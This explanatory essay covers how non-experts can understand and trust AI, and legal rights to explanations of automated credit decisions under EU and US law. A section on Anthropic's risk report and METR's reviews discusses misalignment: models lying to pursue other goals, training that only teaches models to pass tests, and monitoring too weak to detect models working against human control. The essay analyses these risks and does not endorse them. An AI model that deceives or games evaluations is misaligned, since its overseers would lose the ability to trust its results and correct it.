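Experts can have these problems too. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the cognitive scientist Molly Crockett argued that AI could help scientists produce more while understanding less. They described three illusions. Scientists may mistake a model's accurate predictions for their own understanding of a phenomenon. They may believe they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI tools can test. They may also think a tool is objective when it reflects the viewpoints of the people who built it and supplied its data.

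The article draws on earlier research rather than an experiment on scientists who use AI. Some evidence supports the first illusion, the illusion of explanatory depth, which psychologists have found in experts as well as novices. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that the problem will grow as access gets easier. Chromik and colleagues cite a closer parallel, in which data scientists and machine learning engineers took visual explanations of models at face value and failed to use them to find problems in the data or the model. None of this evidence shows whether using AI makes scientists understand their subject less well.

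*Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) questions the broader claim that scientists generally suffer from such illusions. The world is so complex that every explanation leaves out some causes, and a scientist who treats an explanation as provisional isn't deceived by it. Heck recommends preregistration, which means recording predictions before seeing the data, and formal models, which force researchers to state their assumptions. Both can expose a gap in understanding, as can writing out how a zip works.

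This is a good reply as long as the scientists make the predictions themselves. If an AI model makes them, a successful test shows that the model predicts well, but the scientists may still not know why. The networks that detected COVID-19 from markers on X-rays would have passed any test that used images from the same sources. Preregistration also can't reveal a hypothesis that nobody thought of, so it does little to prevent the second illusion.

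### Helpful and harmful simplifications

The easiest explanations to follow can be the most misleading. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested how well people understood the information in an explanation and what they concluded about things it left out. With the explanations they found easiest, people understood the given information well but judged the missing information poorly. Adding detail did not reliably fix this, since participants found a description of the model's whole structure both hard to understand and not detailed enough.

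*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reports that learners also tend to assume that understanding something at one level means they understand it at a deeper one. A simplification can therefore do harm even if it is entirely true. "The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom" is exact, short and easy to remember, and it helps people predict the model's output, but it doesn't help them recognize when to overrule the model. "The model ignores bedrooms when it values bathrooms, so it overprices apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms" is nearly as simple and much more useful to a buyer.

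A helpful simplification gives people what they need for the decision they face, including when the simple account or the system itself is likely to fail. Telling people that chatbots predict the next word could help if they learn that a fluent answer may be false, or do harm if they conclude that a chatbot can't do arithmetic. To find out which happens, researchers would have to measure how often people who have heard this explanation accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, not just ask whether they found it clear.

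## What can non-experts reasonably be expected to understand?

Experiments can measure whether an explanation improves people's decisions, but not how much people ought to understand. That depends on what they need the understanding for, how much time and effort it takes to get, and whether someone else could do the checking for them. The public can't reasonably be expected to understand what experts do not. Even when information is available, it can be unreasonable to expect people to read it all. Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its own models has 186 pages, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that summarizes it. At two minutes a page, the report would take more than six hours to read, and it covers about six months at one company.

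Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, describes an explanation as information that lets an audience reach a justified understanding, and adds that the information they need depends on their goals. Someone who wants to build the same Lego castle as a friend needs to know the steps, but someone who only wants to know what the castle cost does not. One person can have several goals involving AI, each of which calls for a different kind of understanding. They may want to know when to check a chatbot's answers, they may want to challenge an automated loan refusal, and they may vote for a government that regulates both uses of AI.

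### The deficit model

Many attempts to educate the public assume that people mistrust or misuse a technology because they lack facts about it, and that experts can fix this by supplying them. Critics call this assumption the deficit model, and it is partly right about AI. Nearly half of the Americans in the 2025 poll thought a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, and a good explanation could correct that.

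But knowing facts seems to influence attitudes less than the model implies. In 2008, Nick Allum and colleagues combined nearly 200 surveys from 40 countries and found only a small positive correlation between knowing scientific facts and having a favourable view of science. For AI the relationship may sometimes be negative, since the Israeli internet users who knew more about certain aspects of AI tended to trust it less.

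The sociologist Brian Wynne made the deeper criticism that experts may lack facts too. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto sheep farms in the hills of north-west England. Government scientists expected the contamination to fall quickly, and the government at first restricted sales for three weeks. The scientists had assumed that caesium would behave as it does in clay soils, which bind it. But the hills have peaty soils, where grass keeps absorbing it, and some restrictions lasted until 2012. The farmers lost confidence in the scientists, and lessons in radiation physics would not have restored it. The scientists had presented an uncertain prediction as firm and paid little attention to what the farmers knew about their land.

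A company that explains AI to the public can make the same mistake. People who use a chatbot at work every day may see failures that its developer never tested for. For some questions, the developer also has no complete explanation to teach.

### Why people have to trust experts

Most people could not check the facts for themselves. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or checked all the work alone. Hardwig argues that if people have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, they have good reasons to believe the claim, even if they don't know the expert's reasons. Refusing to rely on anyone would be less rational, because it would leave people with very few well-founded beliefs.

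They still have to decide which experts to believe. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a non-expert can use:

- how well the experts argue, including how they answer each other's objections
- whether other experts agree with them
- their qualifications and what other specialists think of them
- interests or biases that might influence them
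- how often they have been right before

Track records are especially useful because a non-expert can sometimes check them. Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly.

Non-experts can easily misjudge how much agreement among experts supports a claim. Suppose a claim seems as likely to be true as false, and each of two experts would endorse it 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. One endorsement raises the probability that it is true to 67%. A second raises it to 80% if the experts judge independently. If the second expert always repeats the first, the probability stays at 67%, and more experts who do the same would not raise it.

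### When the experts' own account is incomplete

Hardwig's principle applies only if the expert does have good reasons. In the physics collaboration, no single author understood the whole experiment, but someone understood each part. A large language model has parts that nobody understands, so non-experts may have nobody to defer to.

It can be rational to rely on AI experts even though their account of these systems is incomplete. An expert can have good reasons for a particular claim without a complete theory of the subject. Doctors had good reasons to believe that aspirin relieves pain long before anyone knew how, and patients were right to believe them. AI developers can vouch for how they trained a model and how it scored on a test. They can also make some useful forecasts, such as OpenAI's forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave. But because their account is incomplete, they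 can't vouch for the claim that no possible message would lead a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon.

The narrowing makes deference harder. A non-expert usually can't tell which claims the experts have good reasons for, and so must also trust them about the limits of their knowledge. Goldman's kinds of evidence are also weakest for some of the most important claims. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether more capable AI systems might work against human control. Companies publish test results, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on the tests. Nobody can have a track record of predicting a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

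### Outside experts on Anthropic's risk report

A recent review of misalignment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and employs Cotra, is an example of this kind of deference. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* calls a system misaligned when its behaviour differs from what its developers or users intended. Misalignment can be trivial, such as advising someone to walk to a car wash to avoid traffic, or serious, such as lying to pursue some other goal.

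Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment as low, based on several claims, including that its models probably don't have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment had gone unnoticed, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

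In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from the models of July 2026 was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

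The two conclusions are compatible. A doctor can think that a lump is probably harmless and also that the scan is too blurred to rule out cancer. As an invented example, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and a method gives a reassuring result in 95% of cases where the risk is low. If it also gives one in 70% of cases where the risk is high, a reassuring result lowers the 20% only to about 16%. If it does so in just 10% of those cases, the figure falls below 3%. So a finding that the risk is low means little unless the assessment would probably have detected a high risk if there were one.

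A headline such as "outside experts agree the risk is low" would also leave out why they agree. If the models are safe mainly because they can't do certain things, that reassurance won't last as they improve. Their abilities are also getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, though it judged the results roughly in line with earlier progress.

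Jurkovic and colleagues based their review, which they describe as relatively lightweight, solely on Anthropic's internal report. They made no independent measurements, so the review tested Anthropic's reasoning more than its facts. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had far more access for a later study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and added that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section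 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold meant to give early warning.

Some critics think METR is too close to the companies to be a check on them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Goldman recommends considering this kind of evidence about interests. But METR disclosed the ties itself and published criticism that Anthropic can't have welcomed, so its findings deserve some weight, especially the unfavourable ones.

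Cotra instead proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge whether the evaluators are competent. Most non-experts will never read that evidence, but they would still benefit, because agreement among scientists who had examined it separately would be much more reliable than agreement among scientists who had all read the same summary. Redactions limit how much of the evidence outside scientists can examine.

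### Knowing how it works or where it fails

Experts can vouch for only some claims, so it matters what non-experts should know or rely on. One answer is that everyone should learn roughly how AI systems work, just as everyone learns roughly how the heart works in school. For a language model, they would learn that its behaviour comes from training, not from rules programmers wrote. This knowledge also applies to systems they have never seen.

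The best objection is that such understanding may not improve anyone's decisions. In the apartment experiments, people who saw a model's exact formula corrected its worst mistakes less than people who did not see it. Supporters can reply that these people were judging one case at a time, whereas citizens have to judge general claims about AI. For example, if a company announces that it has removed a harmful behaviour from its chatbot, someone who knows that no line of code contains the behaviour may ask how the company knows it is gone. That benefit is plausible, but the apartment experiments did not test it.

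A less demanding answer is that people need only a pragmatic understanding of what a system does and where it fails. Drivers need to know that braking takes longer on ice, but not how brakes work. This approach has better evidence, since a short warning beside the unusual apartments did improve people's estimates. But an AI system's failures don't form a short, stable list. A chatbot may solve a hard problem and fail at one that looks easier, and an update may change both results. Suppliers could still keep lists of failures up to date, as drug companies do with side effects. Some warnings also still apply after most updates, such as not to take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy.

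This seems the better of the two answers for people who use AI. It helps people much less when others use AI on them. A self-employed loan applicant who knows that the lender's model is unreliable for the self-employed still can't get the decision changed.

### Relying on tested reliability

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people can be justified in believing the results of a computer simulation that nobody can follow step by step, as long as the process gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability can come from testing the program and comparing its results with the world, from checking that the results still hold after small changes in the assumptions, from the record of similar methods, and from experts' judgement. Non-experts need good reasons to think that someone competent has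 collected this evidence, but they don't have to collect it themselves.

One objection is that a system can be reliable on average but unreliable for a particular person. If a model is correct for 97% of employees and 77% of the self-employed, and one applicant in ten is self-employed, it is correct for 95% of all applicants. Testing each group separately helps, but everyone belongs to many groups, and narrower groups have fewer cases to test.

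Another objection is that people sometimes need reasons as well as correct answers. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, describe the worry that even an extremely reliable AI system could not fully take part in science or public debate, because both depend on giving and assessing reasons. They think diverse teams of AI agents could overcome this. In the meantime, someone who is given a success rate but no reasons for a decision has no reasoning to dispute.

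Reliabilists can answer with the example of a patient who would choose a more effective treatment over one that doctors can explain. Lazar accepts the example but thinks it depends on three conditions: trials can measure how well the treatment works, patients have good reasons to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same outcome. These conditions often fail when AI is used to exercise power. If a judge detains a defendant because an algorithm predicts another arrest, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have been arrested again if released.

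Lazar's conditions are a good guide to when tested reliability is enough. A weather forecast meets them easily. A lender's model meets them less well, because the lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, and the lender's interests differ from theirs. The claim that a model has no hidden misalignment meets them even less well, because there is no record of known cases on which to test a method for detecting it.

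### The duty to explain

Lazar's answer places the main burden on those who use AI to exercise power, which Lazar defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or attitudes when those people can't do the same in return. Good results alone don't justify this power. Its holders must also have the right to decide and follow proper procedures, such as applying clear rules and treating like cases alike.

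People can't hold anyone to these standards if the relevant facts are secret. Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents at random to be litter constables and keeps no record. A constable who orders a passer-by to pick up litter can't show any authority to give the order, and Lazar argues that the town has therefore failed to grant any.

Lazar argues that those who govern with AI must be able to explain their decisions to any "reasonably competent" citizen. The explanation should cover the rules the system applies, the data it uses, how robust its decisions are, and who is responsible for them. Lazar does not ask them to explain how a model's weights produce its output, or to give everyone an account of every decision, and expects citizens to make some effort too.

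Lazar's example is Robodebt, an automated system that averaged people's income over time and sent thousands of Australians demands to repay welfare benefits. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. They earned $26,000 that year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. A system that applies this average to every fortnight will treat them as having earned $1,000 in each fortnight when they claimed benefits, and will send them a demand for repayment. Anyone who can follow this example can see that the rule was wrong, so people lacked information about the rule rather than technical skill.

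Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) argues instead from the individual's interests. People subject to an institution's decisions need explanations so that they can plan how to act and challenge mistakes, which Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. Lazar considers the two arguments complementary. A lender could do much to meet the duty Lazar describes by explaining its system to the public, but Vredenburgh's argument gives a rejected applicant a stronger claim to an explanation of their own case.

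### Humans can't fully explain themselves either

The best-known objection to both arguments is that they hold machines to a higher standard than people. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. None mentioned its position when asked why they chose it. A loan officer's explanation for refusing a loan may be no more accurate than the shoppers' explanations.

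Lazar replies that institutions don't need access to anyone's private thoughts. A loan officer can show which procedure they followed, what evidence they had, whether they treated similar applicants alike and who authorized them to decide. A lender can show the same things about a model. This is a good reply, though in making it Lazar concedes that the inner workings of both are often irrelevant.

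There are also reasons to expect more of a model than of a person in some respects. A faulty model can make the same mistake in thousands of cases, while different loan officers at least have different prejudices. A lender can also test a model by changing one detail of an application and running the model again, but a loan officer can't forget the first application and decide afresh.

### A refused loan

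Suppose a lender uses a large neural network trained on past loans. The network estimates that an applicant has a 12% chance of defaulting, and the lender refuses the loan. This estimate means the applicant has an 88% chance of repaying, although they may assume the network predicted that they wouldn't repay. The refusal also depends on the maximum risk the lender chose to accept. If the lender earns €600 when a borrower repays and loses €5,400 when one defaults, it breaks even at a risk of 10%. At 12%, it would lose an average of €120 per loan. The applicant can understand this without knowing anything about neural networks, and can ask whether the €5,400 loss is realistic.

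The lender can also show the applicant the data used in the decision. Suppose the record includes a debt of €5,000 that the applicant paid off last year. The lender can correct the record and run the network again, and if the estimate falls to 9%, the refusal was a mistake by the lender's own standard. The lender can also find out which other changes would have reversed the decision, and test whether the network would treat an otherwise identical applicant of another race differently, although Lazar warns that such tests can miss discrimination because models are good at inferring race from other data.

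Another check is to train the network several times from different random starts. If four out of ten equally accurate versions would have accepted the applicant, the refusal was partly due to chance. Few applicants would think to ask for this check, but it would give them a strong argument.

Nobody can tell an applicant who was refused a loan whether they would have repaid it, and this would also be true if a loan officer had made the decision. At present, nobody can give the applicant an explanation of a large network's calculation that is both exact and short enough to follow. Any list of the "main reasons" for the refusal is therefore an approximation, and the lender should say which reference applicant it used for comparison. The lender may know that frequent changes of address raise the estimated risk of default, but not whether moving house causes defaults or tends to occur alongside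 something else that does.

To contest the refusal, the applicant needs the data, the limit, the results of the reruns, and access to a person with the authority to change the decision, but doesn't need to understand the network. The lender has to keep the version of the network it used, or nobody can repeat the calculation. The applicant may also object to the evidence itself. Lazar suggests that browsing history shouldn't affect someone's credit, and this objection would stand even if browsing history predicted defaults well. Because the lender has an interest in offering harmless-sounding reasons, somebody independent should be able to run the same checks. Laws in some countries already require some of these measures.

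### What a non-expert can know today

Someone who knows no mathematics can still know a good deal about AI that is true as of late 2026:

- Training, not hand-written rules, determines most of what a model does, so a developer can't remove a bad habit by deleting a line of code.
- A chatbot builds its answer one piece of text at a time. Some chatbots also search the web, so it is worth checking whether an answer comes with a source and whether the source supports it.
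- Length, fluency and a confident tone are poor signs that an answer is right.
- A chatbot's description of how it reached an answer may not match what happened inside it.
- Developers can explain only small parts of a large model's behaviour, even though they can look up every number in it.
- Tests can show roughly how often a system fails in situations like those tested. They can't show that it will never fail.
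- An update can change how a system behaves even if its name stays the same.
- People choose the data, the goal and the limit that turns a score into a decision, and anyone can ask them to justify those choices.
- Experts can believe that a risk is low without having enough evidence to rule it out. In October 2026, that was METR's view of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models of that July.

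## What does the law require people to be told?

A rejected loan applicant needs reasons short enough to read and accurate enough to use in disputing the decision. In the European Union (EU), people have a right to such reasons when a computer alone makes an important decision about them, and judges have had to decide what explanation is adequate when the full calculation would be unreadable. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before they used neural networks. The EU's newer AI Act adds duties, some of which don't apply yet.

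| Rule | Who has to tell whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A company explains an automated decision to the person it affects | Applies since 2018 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender gives a rejected applicant its main reasons | Applies since the 1970s |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Organizations help their staff learn about AI | Applies since February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
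| AI Act, Article 86 | An organization explains a decision based on a high-risk AI system to the person it affects | Applies since August 2026 on paper, but probably not yet in practice |
| AI Act, Article 13 | A developer gives instructions to the organizations that use its high-risk system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company may make them if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes them or if the person has explicitly agreed. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful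 information about the logic involved".

These rules left a gap when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. Schufa, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay, and banks use its scores to refuse loans. If only the bank counted as making a decision, applicants would have to ask the bank about a calculation it had never seen, and Schufa could reply that it had decided nothing. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in December 2023 by ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it. The law firm Arthur Cox points out in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the judgment did not settle how much the agency then has to explain.

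### A phone contract for €10 a month

That question came up in the dispute behind the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough.

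The court was right, because a statement about weights can be true without explaining the decision. Suppose an agency gives a customer 90 points for age and 20 for address, takes the average, and requires 60. The customer fails with a score of 55. A customer who is told only that the two facts count equally can't tell that the address was the problem, or that an address worth 30 points would have been enough.

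CK received no further information, so she asked a court in Vienna to enforce the decision. An expert appointed by that court wanted the agency to disclose the data it had used, the formula, the points CK received for each factor and the ranges of values that earn the same points. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so CK could check whether the agency had applied the same rule to everyone. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this.

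The CJEU began with the word "meaningful". The equivalent word in the Dutch version of the GDPR means "useful", the Romanian one means "relevant", and the German one can suggest that the information is intelligible or has some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They then looked at the information's purpose, which is mainly to let people give their point of view and contest the decision. People can't do either effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

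From this the CJEU drew several conclusions:

- People have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result in their case.
- A complex formula is not enough by itself, and neither is a detailed list of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that people can understand which of their data the company used and how.
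- A company can't avoid the duty by pointing out that its system is complex.
- For a credit profile, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The first conclusion settled a long argument among lawyers about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. The GDPR mentions this right only in its introductory recitals, which aren't binding by themselves, and in 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it didn't exist. The last conclusion describes something close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed as an alternative.

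The second conclusion applies only to complex formulas. A court might well accept the three rules that Rudin offers in place of COMPAS, because they are both the whole algorithm and a readable explanation of it.

### Trade secrets and false explanations

Austrian law generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country can't decide this in advance. A company that claims secrecy has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

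This arrangement gives a system's complete specification a practical use, because an authority could have an expert rerun the system with a different address to check whether the company's explanation was true. The GDPR already lets authorities demand any information they need for their work.

CK's case shows why someone has to check the explanations people are given. According to the Vienna court, the agency gave CK information, including a score, that suggested her credit was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. A clear explanation of the wrong calculation is worse than none, because it gives the person nothing to contest. The CJEU held that if the two results differed, the agency had to explain why. It did not give CK an automatic right to the formula or to other people's scores, so she may have to rely on an authority or court to verify what the agency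 tells her. That can be slow. The CJEU's judgment came more than five years after the Austrian court ruled in CK's favour, and the case then had to return to Vienna.

### Which approximations would be adequate?

The CJEU requires an explanation to be concise and to describe what the company "actually applied". For a large neural network, making the explanation more concise tends to make it less accurate, and the court didn't specify in its judgment how much inaccuracy is acceptable.

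A counterfactual, such as "you would have got the loan with a debt of €15,000 and the same income", is the safest choice because it is short and the lender can confirm it by running the system once. But one counterfactual doesn't describe a procedure, so a company would probably also have to list the data it used and say what the score measures and where the limit is.

Surrogate models are riskier, because their weights can be right for one applicant and wrong for another. A lender that presented such weights as its general policy would be describing a principle it never applied. Its statement could be accurate, though, if it said that the weights hold only for small changes from the applicant's present situation. So an approximation can probably meet the CJEU's standard if the lender also states its limits.

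The rules may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the governments agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but they still have to negotiate, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until that process ends, the existing articles and the CJEU's reading of them apply.

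### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The American rules require less detail but cover more decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, anyone whose application a lender turns down is entitled to the specific reasons, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The Act's implementing regulation requires the principal reasons, and "your score was too low" does not count as one. Its official commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short.

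For scoring systems that award points, the commentary suggests two ways to choose the reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 35 | 45 |
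| Debt | 20 | 30 | 28 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 60 | 77 | 87 |

The main reason is debt, where the applicant is 10 points behind, under the first method and payment history, where the gap is 15 points, under the second. The credit SHAP assigns to each factor also depends on the reference applicant. American regulators thus accepted long ago that a refusal can have more than one correct list of main reasons. But the lender doesn't have to state in the notice which comparison it made, so an applicant who pays off debt may not know that a better payment history would have helped as much.

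In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, said lenders must give specific reasons for denying credit even if their algorithms are too complex for them to understand. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the Act itself requires specific reasons, so only Congress can remove that duty.

A notice that gives "length of residence" as the reason for refusing a loan would satisfy American law but might fail in Europe, because it names a piece of data without the procedure or principle behind the decision. It also gives the applicant little to argue with. But American law requires reasons even when a loan officer made the decision, while the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only automated decisions.

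### Instructions for the organizations that use AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for employment, education, law enforcement and credit assessment, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. The Act distinguishes between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work, such as a bank that buys a credit-scoring system.

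*Recital 72* of the Act presents transparency as a response to the "opacity and complexity" of some systems. In the European Commission's current text, *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. When appropriate, the instructions must also report how well the system performs for particular groups. They need to describe technical features that help explain the output only "where applicable".

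Article 13 therefore mainly requires pragmatic understanding. If a bank learns from the instructions that a system is less accurate for self-employed applicants, it can send their applications to a loan officer, even if nobody knows why the accuracy differs. The instructions must cover the limits of the system's performance, but the article doesn't expressly require the provider to disclose what it doesn't understand about the system. A bank could receive complete instructions and wrongly assume that the provider can explain every score.

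Providers don't have to comply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July, partly because technical standards were late. It delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

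### A second right to an explanation

The European Commission's text of *Article 86* lets people affected by a decision ask the deployer of a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

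Unlike the GDPR's right, the one in Article 86 doesn't require a computer to have decided alone, so it would help an applicant whose loan officer weighed a network's estimate against other documents before refusing. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and after the Schufa ruling the GDPR covers many cases in which a person merely follows a score. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, published an analysis arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect for such reasons. The consumer organization BEUC is more hopeful, and *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) says explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. The CJEU read the GDPR's right with that purpose in mind, so it may well read Article 86 the same way.

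Probably no one can use Article 86 yet. An Austrian government manual, the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), told consumers that the article would apply from 2 August 2026, and the AI Omnibus did not postpone it by name. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk for uses such as credit don't apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use on that date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, these provisions leave a bank's present scoring system outside the Act, perhaps for years. Until that changes, the bank's customers will have to rely on the GDPR.

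### What official definitions of AI literacy include

Article 4 of the AI Act originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they only have to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", and the European Parliament and Council added that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The Parliament and Council cited the burden on small companies and said that one strict duty doesn't suit every organization. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the softer duty still binds both providers and deployers.

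The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms (quoted in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*, Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025). The definition includes people affected by AI systems, but Article 4 requires measures only for staff and others who operate a system on the organization's behalf. For example, a bank has to help its loan officers understand its scoring system, but it has no such duty to loan applicants.

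Gültekin-Várkonyi also summarizes how two international organizations describe AI literacy. UNESCO's description covers the knowledge, skills and values that people need to use and evaluate AI responsibly, and the World Economic Forum's includes the ability to assess AI's limits. Neither these summaries nor the Act's definition mentions that experts' own knowledge is incomplete. Someone could meet all three standards and still believe that a chatbot's developer can explain any answer it gives.

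In May 2025, the European Commission and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published a draft framework for AI literacy in schools. Its four parts cover engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. Among other things, pupils are supposed to learn that AI systems detect patterns in data and that generative AI uses probabilities to produce its output. This would correct the common belief that chatbots look up their answers in a database. The framework may also influence what adults learn, because the AI Omnibus mentions it as something the Commission and governments could take into account when they support literacy at work.

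Neither of those facts tells pupils how much experts can explain, so teachers would have to add that themselves.

### Do these duties ask for the impossible?

None of these provisions requires a short and exact account of everything a system does, so Rao's theorem doesn't make them impossible to meet. The American rules require the principal reasons for one refusal, Article 86 the main elements of one decision, and Article 13 enough information to use a system properly. The CJEU held that a detailed description of every step would not be an adequate explanation. Approximations can meet most of these duties, and some adequate explanations, such as a tested counterfactual, are exact about what they cover.

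Harder cases are likely when a company uses a language model to make decisions. Suppose a lender uses one to read applicants' letters and reject applicants who seem unreliable. The lender can change a letter and run the model again to see whether the decision changes, but there are countless ways to change a letter, and a trivial rewording might reverse the decision for no identifiable reason. The model's own explanation may not match its computation. The lender might therefore be unable to describe the principles "actually applied", and the CJEU does not accept complexity as an excuse.

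Even then, the lender can comply by using a different system or having a person decide. In effect, the duty to explain limits which systems a company may use for important decisions about people. If Rudin is right about interpretable models, this limit reduces accuracy very little in credit decisions, but the loss could be greater where the evidence is text or images.

The more practical weakness is that these rules don't specify how closely an explanation must match the system. Since different methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal, a company could choose the most harmless-sounding ones. Regulators could make this harder by requiring a simple test. If a lender named an applicant's address as the main reason, it would have to run the system again with a typical address and record whether the decision changed. This test would not explain the network and could miss reasons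 that matter only in combination, but it would catch some false explanations before an applicant had to go to court.
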